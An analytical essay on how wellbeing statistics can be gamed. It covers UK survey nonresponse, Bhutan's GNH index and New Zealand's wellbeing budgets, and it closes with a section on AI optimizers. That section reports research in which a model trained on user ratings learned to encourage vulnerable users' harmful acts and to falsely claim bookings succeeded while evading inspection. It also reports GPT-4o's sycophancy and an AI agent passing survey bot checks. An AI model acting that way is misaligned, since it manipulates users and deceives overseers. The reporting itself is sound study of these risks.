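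The Labour Force Survey's response rate was historically around 50 per cent and had fallen to 40 per cent by 2020, according to Kernohan, deputy editor of the higher education website Wonkhe. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) gives rates of 12.7 per cent for July to September 2023 and 21.3 per cent for early 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 the rate was 25.5 per cent, or 29.1 per cent including households whose answers ONS had imputed. UKPOL's *ONS Admits Error Affecting Labour Market Data* reports that ONS assigned too few interviewers to the survey between 3 May and 10 June, so the rate may have dipped again since. The response rate for the main American labour market survey has also fallen, from over 90 per cent in 2010 to below 70 per cent, according to Economics Observatory's *Labour market statistics*.

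A low response rate does not by itself make an average wrong. The error also depends on how much the people who respond differ from those who do not:

error in the mean = share not responding × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

At a response rate of 25.5 per cent, if respondents score 0.1 points higher than non-respondents on average, the unweighted mean is about 0.07 points too high. ONS attributes part of the recovery in the number of interviews to a larger initial sample, which reduces random error but does not reduce this bias if the same kinds of people keep refusing.

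Some respondents also drop out before the last of the survey's five interviews, disproportionately those who are in their twenties, unemployed or living in Inner London. People in households of six or more made up 4.2 per cent of respondents at the first interview, but only 1.4 per cent of those who took part in all five.

ONS tries to correct for such losses by weighting the wellbeing answers to match the population by age, sex, area, country of birth and housing tenure. It added tenure during the pandemic because fewer renters took part after it switched to telephone interviews. Weighting by tenure works well if the renters who respond are like those who do not.

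Suppose 40 per cent of adults rent and the rest own their homes. Renters average 6.5 and owners 7.5, so the true mean is 7.10. A fifth of renters are depressed and score 4.5, while other renters score 7. In the survey, 20 per cent of renters and 30 per cent of owners respond, and depressed renters are half as likely to respond as other renters. The unweighted mean is then 7.26. Weighting by tenure lowers it only to 7.19, because depressed renters are still underrepresented.

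### What happened to the official figures

In October 2024 the annual wellbeing figures lost their status as accredited official statistics and became "official statistics in development". Accreditation means that the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) has found that statistics comply with its code of practice. *OSR's statement on the Labour Force Survey derived estimates* lists 14 sets of statistics that lost accreditation because of problems with the two surveys.

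ONS also paused its annual wellbeing bulletin, which gave figures for individual local authorities, but kept publishing national and regional estimates. In *Temporary pause of the Personal well-being in the UK release*, Fitzner told the regulator that the main users had expressed "limited concerns". Local leaders would presumably have objected more strongly if their funding or jobs had depended on the figures.

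The status of the wellbeing statistics is unclear. ONS's *Quarterly personal well-being statistics, May 2026* (2026) labels them as accredited, but ONS still classes labour market statistics from the same survey as being in development. The survey's annual sample has grown to about 175,000 people, but Research Live's *ONS outlines details of health, wellbeing and climate statistics cuts* reports that ONS is now reducing the extra interviews in England, which will make local figures less precise.

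A change in who responds to a survey can look like a change in the country. In figures published in October 2026, for example, the UK's Labour Force Survey put the annual rise in employees at 314,000, while payroll records indicated a fall of 92,000. ONS said improvements to the survey had probably raised the growth estimate temporarily, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026).

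*Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes early research that links tax and survey records to find out how employment affects survey response. Tax records do not show how satisfied people are with their lives, so a similar response bias in a wellbeing average would be harder to detect.

### When a policy moves people out of the frame

Suppose a town has 100 adults. Ten live in a care home outside the survey's sampling frame, and the other 90 have an average life satisfaction of 7.0. Five of the 90, who each score 4, then move into the care home. The total score of the people counted falls from 630 to 610 and their number falls from 90 to 85, so the published mean rises to 7.18 even though nobody's satisfaction has changed.

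Removing people from an average has the same effect on it as raising their scores to the average of those who remain. To reach 7.18 by helping the same five people, the town would have had to raise each person's score by more than three points, which would be a remarkable success.

The opposite can happen when a policy brings people into the sampling frame. If five homeless people who would have scored 2 get flats and now score 5, the published mean falls from 7.0 to 6.89. An official with a target for the mean would be penalised for housing them.

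Governments regularly move people into or out of sampling frames for reasons unrelated to wellbeing surveys, and any effect on the average is a side effect. Courts send people to prison, conscription puts young people in barracks, and the British government has housed tens of thousands of asylum seekers in hotels, which are not private households. In late 2017, after a fatal fire, Beijing evicted large numbers of migrant workers from housing it considered unsafe. The city also wanted to limit its population, so getting people to leave may have been part of the aim, but there is no sign that anyone was trying to improve a survey score.

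Survey offices can lose people for practical reasons too. During the pandemic, ONS began to record households as refusals if they had not taken part in two consecutive rounds, and did not try them again in the next round. This reduced interviewers' workloads but gave up on people who were hard to reach. ONS ended the practice in December 2025.

By contrast, if officials cut off telephones in Shiqiao on the day of the survey, they meant to keep people out of it. English hospitals that take patients off waiting lists are a less clear case, because they remove them deliberately but often for a good reason.

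Removing unhappy people from the sampling frame raises the average whether or not anyone intends it. A ministry that pilots 100 policies and expands the one with the highest score could unknowingly choose a policy that pushes unhappy people out of the frame. A town's average may rise because higher rents have driven out its poorer residents. Researchers can detect both problems by following the original respondents wherever they go. In the care-home example, the original 90 people would still average 7.0.

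### Small gains for many, severe losses for a few

A mean can mislead even if the survey reaches everyone. Suppose that, of the 90 people in the example, 5 start with a score of 4, 10 with 6, 50 with 7 and 25 with 8. The table shows two changes from this starting point. In the first, the five lowest scorers leave the sampling frame. In the second, everyone stays, but a policy raises 30 people from 7 to 8 and lowers those five from 4 to 0. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are.

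| Measure | At the start | Five leave the frame | 30 gain a point, five fall to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.00 | 7.18 | 7.11 |
| Share scoring 4 or less | 5.6% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Mean of the lowest tenth | 4.9 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.62 | 1.85 |

The policy raises the mean even though five people fall to the bottom of the scale. The share of people with low life satisfaction, which ONS defines as a score of 4 or less, stays the same because those five were already in that group. The harm shows up in both the mean of the lowest tenth and the standard deviation.

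When the five people leave the sampling frame, however, all four measures improve, and the mean improves by the smallest proportion. A government that replaces the mean with a measure focused on unhappy people therefore has more to gain from leaving them out of the frame.

O'Connor defines progress mainly as an improvement in the distribution of wellbeing, and thinks the public should decide whether to aim for the greatest good of the greatest number or give priority to people who are suffering. A rise in the average that makes nobody worse off is an improvement on either view. But a survey of different people each year cannot show whether anyone has become worse off, because one person's gain can hide another's loss.

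Mean life satisfaction in the UK was 7.5 in January to March 2026, significantly below the 7.7 of early 2019, according to ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). The share of adults with low life satisfaction was 5.0 per cent, which ONS describes as stable over the same period. A government that had promised to keep wellbeing at its 2019 level would have failed on the mean but could have claimed success on the share with low satisfaction. The fall in the mean probably came mostly from people who still answered 5 or more, which is above the low band.

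Apparent progress also depends on the starting date. ONS reports "some positive progress" on low life satisfaction because the share of people reporting it is lower than five years earlier, but warns that the earlier figure dates from the pandemic.

### How each alternative could be gamed

If the target is to reduce the share of people below a threshold, say a score of 5, the easiest way to meet it is to raise people from 4 to 5. Raising someone from 0 to 4 would probably do far more good but would not count towards the target. Any index built on thresholds, such as Bhutan's, creates some incentive of this kind. A government could also choose the threshold after seeing the results.

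A target for the lowest tenth gives officials a reason to help the people with the lowest scores, but officials can neglect everyone else as long as nobody falls into that group. The measure also depends on few respondents. In a survey of 1,000 people, persuading 50 of the 100 lowest scorers to answer two points higher could raise the mean of the lowest tenth by up to one point, but the overall mean by only 0.1. Some people are in the lowest tenth because they habitually choose low numbers, so help may go to them instead of to people in greater distress.

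A government can reduce inequality in wellbeing by making contented people less satisfied. If the 25 people who score 8 fell to 7, the standard deviation would drop from 0.94 to 0.73, although nobody would be better off. A campaign that encouraged people to avoid extreme answers would also reduce the standard deviation without changing how anyone felt.

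## How Bhutan and New Zealand built wellbeing measures into government

Bhutan and New Zealand have published wellbeing measures and tried to govern with them. Bhutan has a composite index and a tool for screening new policies, and until 2022 it had a commission that ran the tool. New Zealand used a dashboard to guide its 2019 budget, added wellbeing to its public finance law in 2020 and removed it in 2026.

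### Nine domains and 33 cutoffs

Bhutan's fourth king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, introduced Gross National Happiness (GNH) as a national goal in the 1970s, but the GNH index came much later. The index records whether each person has enough of 33 things, which its designers group into nine equally weighted domains. It does not come from asking people how happy they are. *GNH 2022* (Ura, Alkire and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the index's third survey, for which interviewers questioned 11,052 people aged 15 and over.

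| Domain | Indicators | Example of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological wellbeing | Life satisfaction, positive emotions, negative emotions, spirituality | A life satisfaction score of at least 19 out of 25 |
| Health | Self-reported health, healthy days, disability, mental health | At least 26 healthy days in the past month |
| Time use | Work, sleep | No more than eight hours' work a day |
| Education | Literacy, schooling, knowledge, values | Six years of schooling |
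| Culture | Artisan skills, cultural participation, native language, traditional etiquette | At least six days a year at community events |
| Good governance | Political participation, services, government performance, fundamental rights | Intending to vote, and attending a local meeting in the past year |
| Community vitality | Donations of time and money, safety, community relationships, family | Not a victim of crime in the past year |
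| Ecology | Wildlife damage, urban problems, environmental responsibility, ecological problems | No wildlife damage to the household's crops |
| Living standards | Income, assets, housing | At least 32,951 ngultrum a year per household member |

According to an article in Kuensel, a Bhutanese newspaper, the designers based the cutoffs on international norms, national standards and consultations. A person who reaches the cutoff for an indicator has "sufficiency" in it, and their overall sufficiency is the sum of the weights of the indicators in which they have sufficiency.

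Life satisfaction carries only a twenty-seventh of the weight in Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index. The index measures it by adding up people's satisfaction with their health, occupation, family, standard of living and work-life balance, rather than by using the single 0-to-10 question.

A second cutoff then divides the population in two. People with sufficiency in at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators count as happy, and everyone else is "not yet happy". The official explanation, which Middlebury's *What is 'Gross National Happiness?'* quotes, is that people do not need everything on the list. Some indicators do not apply to them, and someone without education or electricity may find other ways to live well. The index is

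GNH = share happy + (share not yet happy × their average sufficiency)

For 2022 this gives 0.481 + 0.519 × 0.579 = 0.781.

### Who is worth helping under the formula

Each happy person adds 1 to the total, and each person who is not yet happy adds their sufficiency score as a fraction. Lifting someone from 60 to 67 per cent therefore adds 0.40 to the total, while lifting someone from 40 to 47 per cent adds only 0.07. The index does not change when someone rises from 67 to 100 per cent or falls back to 67.

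The jump at the threshold comes from the Alkire-Foster method, which economists developed to measure poverty. A poverty measure counts how far poor people fall short and ignores the shortfalls of people who are not poor. In the same way, Bhutan's index counts a shortfall of 35 points for someone with 65 per cent sufficiency but none for someone with 66 per cent.

As with any threshold, the easiest gains come from people just below it. In 2022, 45.5 per cent of adults were in this group, with sufficiency of at least 50 but less than 66 per cent and an average of 59.7 per cent.

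A single indicator can move someone over the threshold for being counted as happy. Time use has only two indicators, so each carries 5.6 per cent of the total weight. If a farmer with 61 per cent sufficiency cuts the working day from nine hours to eight, the farmer counts as happy and adds 0.39 to the total. A farmer with 40 per cent sufficiency who makes the same change adds 0.056. The index would rise just as much if the first farmer still worked nine hours but reported eight.

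The cutoffs for individual indicators create a similar problem. Adults reach sufficiency in schooling when they complete a sixth year, so someone who goes from no schooling to five years is still not counted as sufficient. Someone whose sleep improves from four hours a night to seven is not counted as sufficient either, because the cutoff is eight.

### Rising scores and flat life satisfaction

The index has risen in each survey.

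| Survey | GNH index | Happy | Average sufficiency of the not yet happy | Below 50 per cent sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.743 | 40.9% | 56.6% | 10.4% |
| 2015 | 0.756 | 43.4% | 57.0% | 8.8% |
| 2022 | 0.781 | 48.1% | 57.9% | 6.4% |

About four fifths of the rise in Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index between 2015 and 2022 came from an increase in the share of people classed as happy, and the rest came from higher sufficiency among those not yet happy.

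Housing improved by far the most. The share of people who reached the housing cutoff, which depends on the roof, the toilet and the number of people per room, rose from 58 to 89 per cent. Given the indicator's weight, this added about 1.1 percentage points to the average adult's sufficiency, which rose by only about 1.2 points in total. Losses elsewhere nearly cancelled out gains in income, schooling, literacy and public services. Participation in cultural events fell by 14 points, and healthy days and political participation fell by 11 to 12 points each. The interviews took place between April and July 2022, so the pandemic probably explains some of these losses.

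The housing gain looks real, since the share of people with a flush toilet rose from 43 to 80 per cent and the government had been running a national sanitation campaign. But the share who reached the life satisfaction cutoff fell from 83.1 per cent in 2010 to 81.1 per cent in 2015, and had hardly changed by 2022, at 81.5 per cent. Over those 12 years, a government could have reported steady success if its target was the GNH index, but no progress if its target was the life satisfaction indicator. Better toilets prevent disease whether or not people feel more satisfied, so the index may capture a benefit that satisfaction ratings miss. The index may also give too much weight to things that matter less to people than its designers assumed.

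The headline figure also depends on which threshold people quote. The index classed 48.1 per cent of adults as happy and another 45.5 per cent as "narrowly happy", which is below its threshold for happy. Asia News Network (2023) reported the combined 93.6 per cent as the share of Bhutanese who "report feeling happy", but it is the share with sufficiency in at least half of the weighted indicators.

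While the index was rising, many Bhutanese were leaving for Australia. Ura and colleagues acknowledge the growing emigration and suggest that a future index might include employment, which none of the 33 indicators covers. Youth unemployment rose from 19.8 per cent in 2017 to 28.6 per cent in 2022. People may leave because wages abroad are much higher, even if their lives at home have improved, so the emigration does not by itself show that the index is wrong.

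Emigration could also raise or lower the index. The score would rise if the people who left were worse off than those who stayed, but adults under 40 score higher than older adults, so losing young people would tend to lower it. A family with a daughter in Australia shares its income among fewer people and may receive money from her, which could lift the remaining members above the income cutoff.

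### Screening new policies

The Centre for Bhutan Studies, the research institute that runs the surveys, developed a policy screening tool in 2008. According to a presentation by the Gross National Happiness (GNH) Commission, the planning body that ran the screening process, the aim was to select policies that enhance GNH and reject those that harm it. The centre's *GNH Screening Tool* lists 23 criteria, including pollution, stress, family and corruption, and officials mark a proposed policy from 1 to 4 on each. On stress, for example, a policy gets 1 if it would increase stress, 2 if the effect is unknown, 3 if it would have no appreciable effect and 4 if it would reduce stress. Scorers had to give reasons for their marks and suggest remedies when they gave a 1 or a 2.

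Another part of the presentation compares two sets of marks for a renewable energy policy, which scored 86.46 from the economic affairs ministry and 83.40 from the Gross National Happiness Commission. Karma Tshiteem, the Commission's secretary, said in an interview with Batra in *Bhutan* that the tool used 26 variables. In that version, a policy with no effect on anything would score 78. Both scores were higher, so the energy policy passed, even though both sets of marks were below neutral on equity, corruption, gender equality, stress and equality before the courts. High marks on other criteria made up for these.

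The ministry's mark may have been higher because officials are generous to their own proposals, but a three-point gap in one case is weak evidence of this. Tshiteem accepted that the marks could be subjective and said the purpose was to enrich debate. Inflated marks would do less harm if officials mainly used the tool to find weaknesses they had overlooked than if the total alone decided whether a policy was approved.

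It is hard to find a decision that the tool clearly changed. The best-known candidate is Bhutan's application to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which the Centre used to illustrate the tool, publishing hypothetical scores from four evaluators. According to The Diplomat's *Bhutan's Long Journey Into the World Trade Organization* (2024), Bhutan applied in 1999 and the process stalled as officials disagreed. Opponents feared that WTO rules would conflict with GNH, and the deadlock seemed to have ended by January 2024. Concern for GNH may well have delayed membership, but this does not show that a screening score did.

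The wider vetting process seems to have had some influence. A ministry had to justify its proposal and consult people, and the proposal then went before the prime minister, the finance minister and the top civil servant from each ministry. In The Bhutanese's *Doing away with GNHC is fine*, an unnamed source said the Cabinet had never overturned a policy that went through the process. But a government that could bypass the screening had little need to manipulate the scores, and the same source named two policies that had bypassed the process. One was a transport agreement with Bangladesh, India and Nepal, which failed to get through parliament. The other lowered the school starting age from six to five, although there were too few classrooms.

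The government dissolved the Commission in October 2022 as part of a civil service reorganisation. Passang (2022), in *Gross National Happiness Commission officially dissolves*, reports that two of its six divisions joined the Cabinet Secretariat and the other four went to the finance ministry. The prime minister, Lotay Tshering, said a committee of senior civil servants would take over the vetting of policies. Business Bhutan's *The Policy Formulation Process* describes the screening tool as part of a protocol in which policymakers submit a concept note to the Cabinet, so the tool may have outlived the Commission. National priorities were also changing, as the concept note for Bhutan's next five-year plan focused on economic recovery and aimed to make Bhutan a high-income country within ten years.

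### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

The New Zealand Treasury developed its Living Standards Framework to help officials consider more than income and growth when they advise ministers. The version used for the 2019 budget was a dashboard covering 12 areas of present wellbeing, such as health, housing, social connections and people's satisfaction with life. It also covered four kinds of resources for the future: natural, human, social, and financial and physical capital.

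Jacinda Ardern's Labour-led government called its 2019 budget the Wellbeing Budget. Ministers used evidence from the framework and advice from experts to choose five priorities: mental health, child wellbeing, the aspirations of Māori and Pacific peoples, a productive nation, and the move to a sustainable economy. Ministries that wanted new money had to explain how their bids would serve these priorities and affect different areas of wellbeing. This gave them a reason to describe the benefits generously, but they did not have to raise any national indicator.

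In 2020 New Zealand's parliament wrote the approach into the Public Finance Act. According to the Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), the amendment required the finance minister to state, before each budget, the wellbeing objectives that would guide it and explain how they would support long-term wellbeing. A report published with the budget then had to explain how the objectives had guided the government's decisions. The Treasury also had to report on the state of wellbeing every four years.

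The law let the government choose its own objectives, as long as they related to social, economic, environmental or cultural wellbeing, or to anything else the government considered good for long-term wellbeing. In 2024 a new government led by the National Party declared that its general policy goals "are also the Government's wellbeing objectives", so it met the requirement without having to change any of them. This resembles gaming, because the government complied formally while doing little for the law's purpose, but it didn't distort a statistic.

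The Treasury considered tightening the law, either by defining wellbeing more precisely or by requiring governments to state their objectives as outcomes for which they would later be accountable. It accepted that clearer requirements would improve transparency and make budgets easier to compare, but it recommended repeal, partly because a stricter law would restrict future governments, which would then be more likely to amend or abolish it.

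### Whether the wellbeing budgets changed spending

Derek Gill wrote the main evaluation that the Treasury cites, published in New Zealand's *Public Sector Journal* in 2024. He concluded that wellbeing budgeting did not seem to have made "any appreciable practical difference in the actual major budget decisions", apart from a few small programmes. If that is right, the priorities changed how governments explained their budgets much more than what they spent.

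A single assessment is weak evidence of the framework's effect. To measure that effect properly, a researcher would need to know what the same ministers would have funded without the framework. A government that already cared about mental health might have spent more on it anyway, and the framework might also have stopped some poor bids before they reached ministers. The Treasury also had an interest in the outcome, because repeal would relieve it of a report that it considered partly redundant. Its quality assurance panel found that the analysis only partly met the required standard, because the Treasury had not consulted the public on the proposals. In a 2018 consultation, most respondents had supported a legal requirement to set wellbeing objectives.

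Opponents of repeal were more concerned about information and accountability than about whether spending had changed. In *NZ Parliament Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), the disability organisation DPA argues that the wellbeing reports provided vital data and that budgets should explain how economic decisions affect everyone, including disabled people. The Treasury had already answered part of this argument by saying that other agencies and non-statutory reports could cover the same ground. But without a legal duty to report, a government can more easily stop publishing figures that embarrass it.

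New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* repealed the wellbeing requirements with effect from 1 July 2026. It abolished the Treasury's wellbeing report and the duty to explain how wellbeing objectives guided the budget. Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line* treats this as the final removal of the wellbeing requirements. Finance ministers must still publish their broad policy goals, and a future government may express them as wellbeing objectives.

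### Whether anyone gamed the measures

Neither country seems to have put enough pressure on its wellbeing indicators to make gaming them worthwhile. In New Zealand, no minister or official had to raise national wellbeing to a particular level, and a government that disliked the law could relabel its goals or repeal the law. Bhutan had a single number that could have served as a target, but it rewarded officials mainly for other things.

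Bhutan's prime minister signs an annual performance agreement with each minister, and the scores count towards the government's rating of each agency. Ura and colleagues examined the 105 initiatives in nine ministries' agreements for 2021–22 to see whether their measures of success mentioned any of the 33 Gross National Happiness (GNH) indicators. Fourteen initiatives mentioned public services and five mentioned schooling, but none mentioned life satisfaction, emotions, working hours, sleep or cultural participation. A minister could therefore get a good rating without improving most of the GNH index.

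This might have diverted effort from the rest of the index. Public services and schooling improved between 2015 and 2022, while cultural participation, sleep and working hours got worse. The pandemic could have caused much of this pattern, and one year's agreements are weak evidence about the other six years. If effort was diverted, the pressure came from the performance agreements, and the GNH index helped to reveal the neglect.

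The survey results also show little sign of gaming. If officials had concentrated on people just below the 66 per cent threshold, many would have ended up just above it. The Centre for Bhutan & GNH Studies' *GNH Indicators as Possible CC Adaptation Indicators* gives the average sufficiency of people between 66 and 77 per cent as 70.80 in 2015 and 70.77 in 2022. If everyone who joined this group had been at 67 per cent, the average would have fallen by about a third of a point. The share of people below 50 per cent also fell by more than a quarter, so officials do not seem to have neglected them to help people near the threshold.

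Respondents were willing to criticise the government. The share who rated its performance highly enough to reach the cutoff fell from 79.5 per cent in 2010 to 33.7 per cent in 2015, and was still 35.7 per cent in 2022. If officials had handed out answer sheets, as in Jiangsu, they would presumably have started with that question. This doesn't rule out coaching on other subjects in some villages, but there are no reports of it like those from China.

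A statistician under orders to raise the published index could also have done so easily, and defended it on technical grounds, by correcting the sample's gender balance. Women made up 63 per cent of the weighted sample in 2022 but only 47.5 per cent of the population aged 15 and over, and their average score was 0.762, compared with 0.814 for men. Weighting the two scores by the true population shares raises the index from 0.781 to 0.789, a difference equal to about a third of the rise since 2015.

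Some of the figures are nevertheless unreliable. According to a chart in the 2022 report, the share of people who felt selfish at least once a day fell from 75 per cent in 2015 to 3 per cent in 2022. A drop that large in seven years is implausible, and the indicator that includes selfishness got slightly worse over the same period, so the chart may have the 2015 answers in reverse order. The report also gives two different income cutoffs for 2022, 32,951 ngultrum in a table and 34,202 in a footnote. These look like ordinary mistakes, but anyone who wanted to adjust the index's result would have 33 cutoffs they could change.

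The pressure on Bhutan's index could increase if GNH scores affect district funding. Ura and colleagues describe early work on using the scores, alongside population, poverty and remoteness, to help decide how much money each district receives. Local officials would then have a reason to encourage gloomy answers if low scores brought more money, or cheerful answers if high scores did.

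## What changes when the optimizer is an AI system

Officials in Jiangsu coached whole villages because they could not know whom the pollsters would call. An AI system with the same target could talk to every resident separately and learn from their replies what raises the score. No government appears to have given an AI system such a target. The closest evidence comes from companies and researchers who trained models on other measures of human approval.

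### Christiano's argument

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the general worry in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. The essay pairs goals that are easy to measure with goals that are hard to measure, such as "improving my reported life satisfaction" with "actually helping me live a good life".

A government that wants higher scores on wellbeing surveys can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It cannot use trial and error to learn whether a message helps people live well, because it has no score for that. It has to understand why an action would do good. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency by trying far more strategies than people could.

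The measure would then gradually stop reflecting the goal. A police force might at first lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime, and later by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. People would notice such problems and improve the measures until the system became too complicated for them to repair. They would then hand the repairs to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Because people really would be getting richer for some of this time, they might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

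Christiano's argument assumes that AI helps much more with measurable goals than with the goals behind them. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* identifies a stronger version of this assumption, that the gap is much larger for machine learning than for human institutions. Christiano also assumes that people cannot simply stop, because countries that slow down would fall behind economically and militarily.

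In the comments on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the gradual decline would last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. Shulman also quoted an earlier passage in which Christiano wrote that controlling what a sensor detects is generally easier than improving the world. A wellbeing survey is a sensor in this sense. But Christiano expected people to prevent blatant tampering for a long time, because most ways of doing it would involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI could recognise.

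### What an AI system adds

An AI system could do four things that an official with a wellbeing target can do only slowly or not at all. Developers and researchers have observed a version of each, but not with a life satisfaction target.

| Addition | Observed so far | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Wider search | Training finds ways to raise a score that developers did not intend | A search through thousands of policies for the largest effect on a survey |
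| Individual contact | Chatbots hold private conversations with hundreds of millions of people | Contact with survey respondents to raise their answers |
| Fast feedback | Companies test changes on users' ratings before release | Rapid learning about what raises life satisfaction |
| Influence over what people want | Conversations change how people judge their own conduct and social lives | Lasting changes in what people expect from life |

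A wider search can backfire if the measure's errors have heavier tails than the real effects.

Fast feedback is the hardest of the four to get from a wellbeing survey. If a region surveys 2,000 people a year and their answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the change from one year to the next has a standard error of about 0.06 points. A system could not learn much about individual policies from such a survey. Its developers would be tempted to train it on something quicker, such as how satisfied people say they are after talking to it. That would add a second proxy, the one with the most evidence of Goodhart effects.

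### Training on engagement and approval

In an early example, Facebook announced in January 2018 that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", a change Mark Zuckerberg presented as good for users' wellbeing. The ranking system measured these interactions by giving points for comments, reactions and shares, so an angry argument could earn points meant for friendly conversation. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which Facebook's researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage, and that publishers and political parties were adapting their posts to it. Facebook denied that a change in ranking was the source of political division.

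*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a more direct form of the problem. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate users who rated its responses. They trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

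The original model behaved well in nearly all the tested situations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly. It also told users that their tickets were booked when the booking tool had failed.

In one version of the experiment, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and gave everyone else appropriate advice. That information described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, an obvious clue, but the researchers report that the result did not depend on it. The chatbot scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An inspector who read 20 of its conversations at random would have had a 67 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

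Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's test scores. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which was harder to detect.

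The experiment had no real users, so it shows what a model learns if some people reward harmful answers but doesn't measure how many people do. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough to teach a model to give such answers. A government that judged such a system by average satisfaction would see a rising score and very few complaints.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

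A milder problem arose with real users the following year. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

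Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. None of the tests it used to approve releases checked for flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) gives the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

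OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, four days after the release started. It could act quickly partly because the flattery was easy to notice. If a system had raised a region's average life satisfaction by a tenth of a point, people would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

### What flattering answers do to people

Later experiments compared how people rate flattering answers with how the answers affect them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of them, chosen at random, got a chatbot that endorsed their actions. Compared with the other half, they rated their chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher, but they were also 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the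 relationship.

Refusing to apologise is not always a mistake, and nobody in these conversations had heard the other person's side. The effects on judgement were larger in a companion experiment, where participants imagined themselves in disputes in which other people had judged them to be wrong. The version Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* (2026) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Fortune (2026) that the flattery affects even users who recognise it.

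The study that comes closest to measuring wellbeing is Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). It followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day, and the rest had no chatbot. Those with a flattering chatbot found it more understanding and helpful than those with a neutral one did. Yet they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three chatbots without knowing how they differed, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

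The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had classed that measure as exploratory. If the difference is real, the developer's choice of training target matters a great deal. Training a system on users' ratings of each conversation would teach it to flatter them, whereas rewarding it for users' satisfaction with their social lives several weeks later would discourage flattery.

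People do not always reward more flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model four sets of instructions. When simulated users pressed it to accept wrong answers, it was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, and 8.7 per cent when told to agree as much as possible. Nearly 400 real people then each used one version to discuss politics or improve an email. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. The researchers detected no difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their emails, so the accurate version had little visible benefit on these tasks.

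*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear that flattery distorts people's choices. The researchers gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 economic decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot. If the chatbot reinforced people's initial leanings, those who leaned in opposite directions would end up further apart.

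An ordinary chatbot gave people 63 per cent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people with opposing leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted the opposite. A chatbot told to be more flattering brought people together less, though it did not drive them apart. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable.

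These results may be compatible if people like about as much flattery as current chatbots give them. Training on approval would then make a blunt model more flattering, but the flattery would not necessarily keep increasing, at least with typical users. The harm also seems to depend on the task. A biased adviser can still provide plenty of useful information for economic decisions, whereas someone who is at fault in a quarrel mainly needs to hear that they are wrong. The same may apply to people with mistaken technical beliefs. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), more of them changed their minds when the chatbot was less flattering.

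### AI-generated survey respondents

An AI system could also raise a survey score without influencing anyone, by answering the survey itself. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes on an invented person's age, income and education and remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls just before the 2024 American election. These polls had about 1,600 respondents on average.

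Fake survey responses can also inflate a life satisfaction average. Adding 20 fake answers of 10 to 1,000 genuine answers averaging 7 raises the mean by about 0.06 points.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than joining a commercial panel and staying on it unnoticed. The journal rejected their letter. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. Their objection is still fair, because Westwood did not test the agent inside a real panel.

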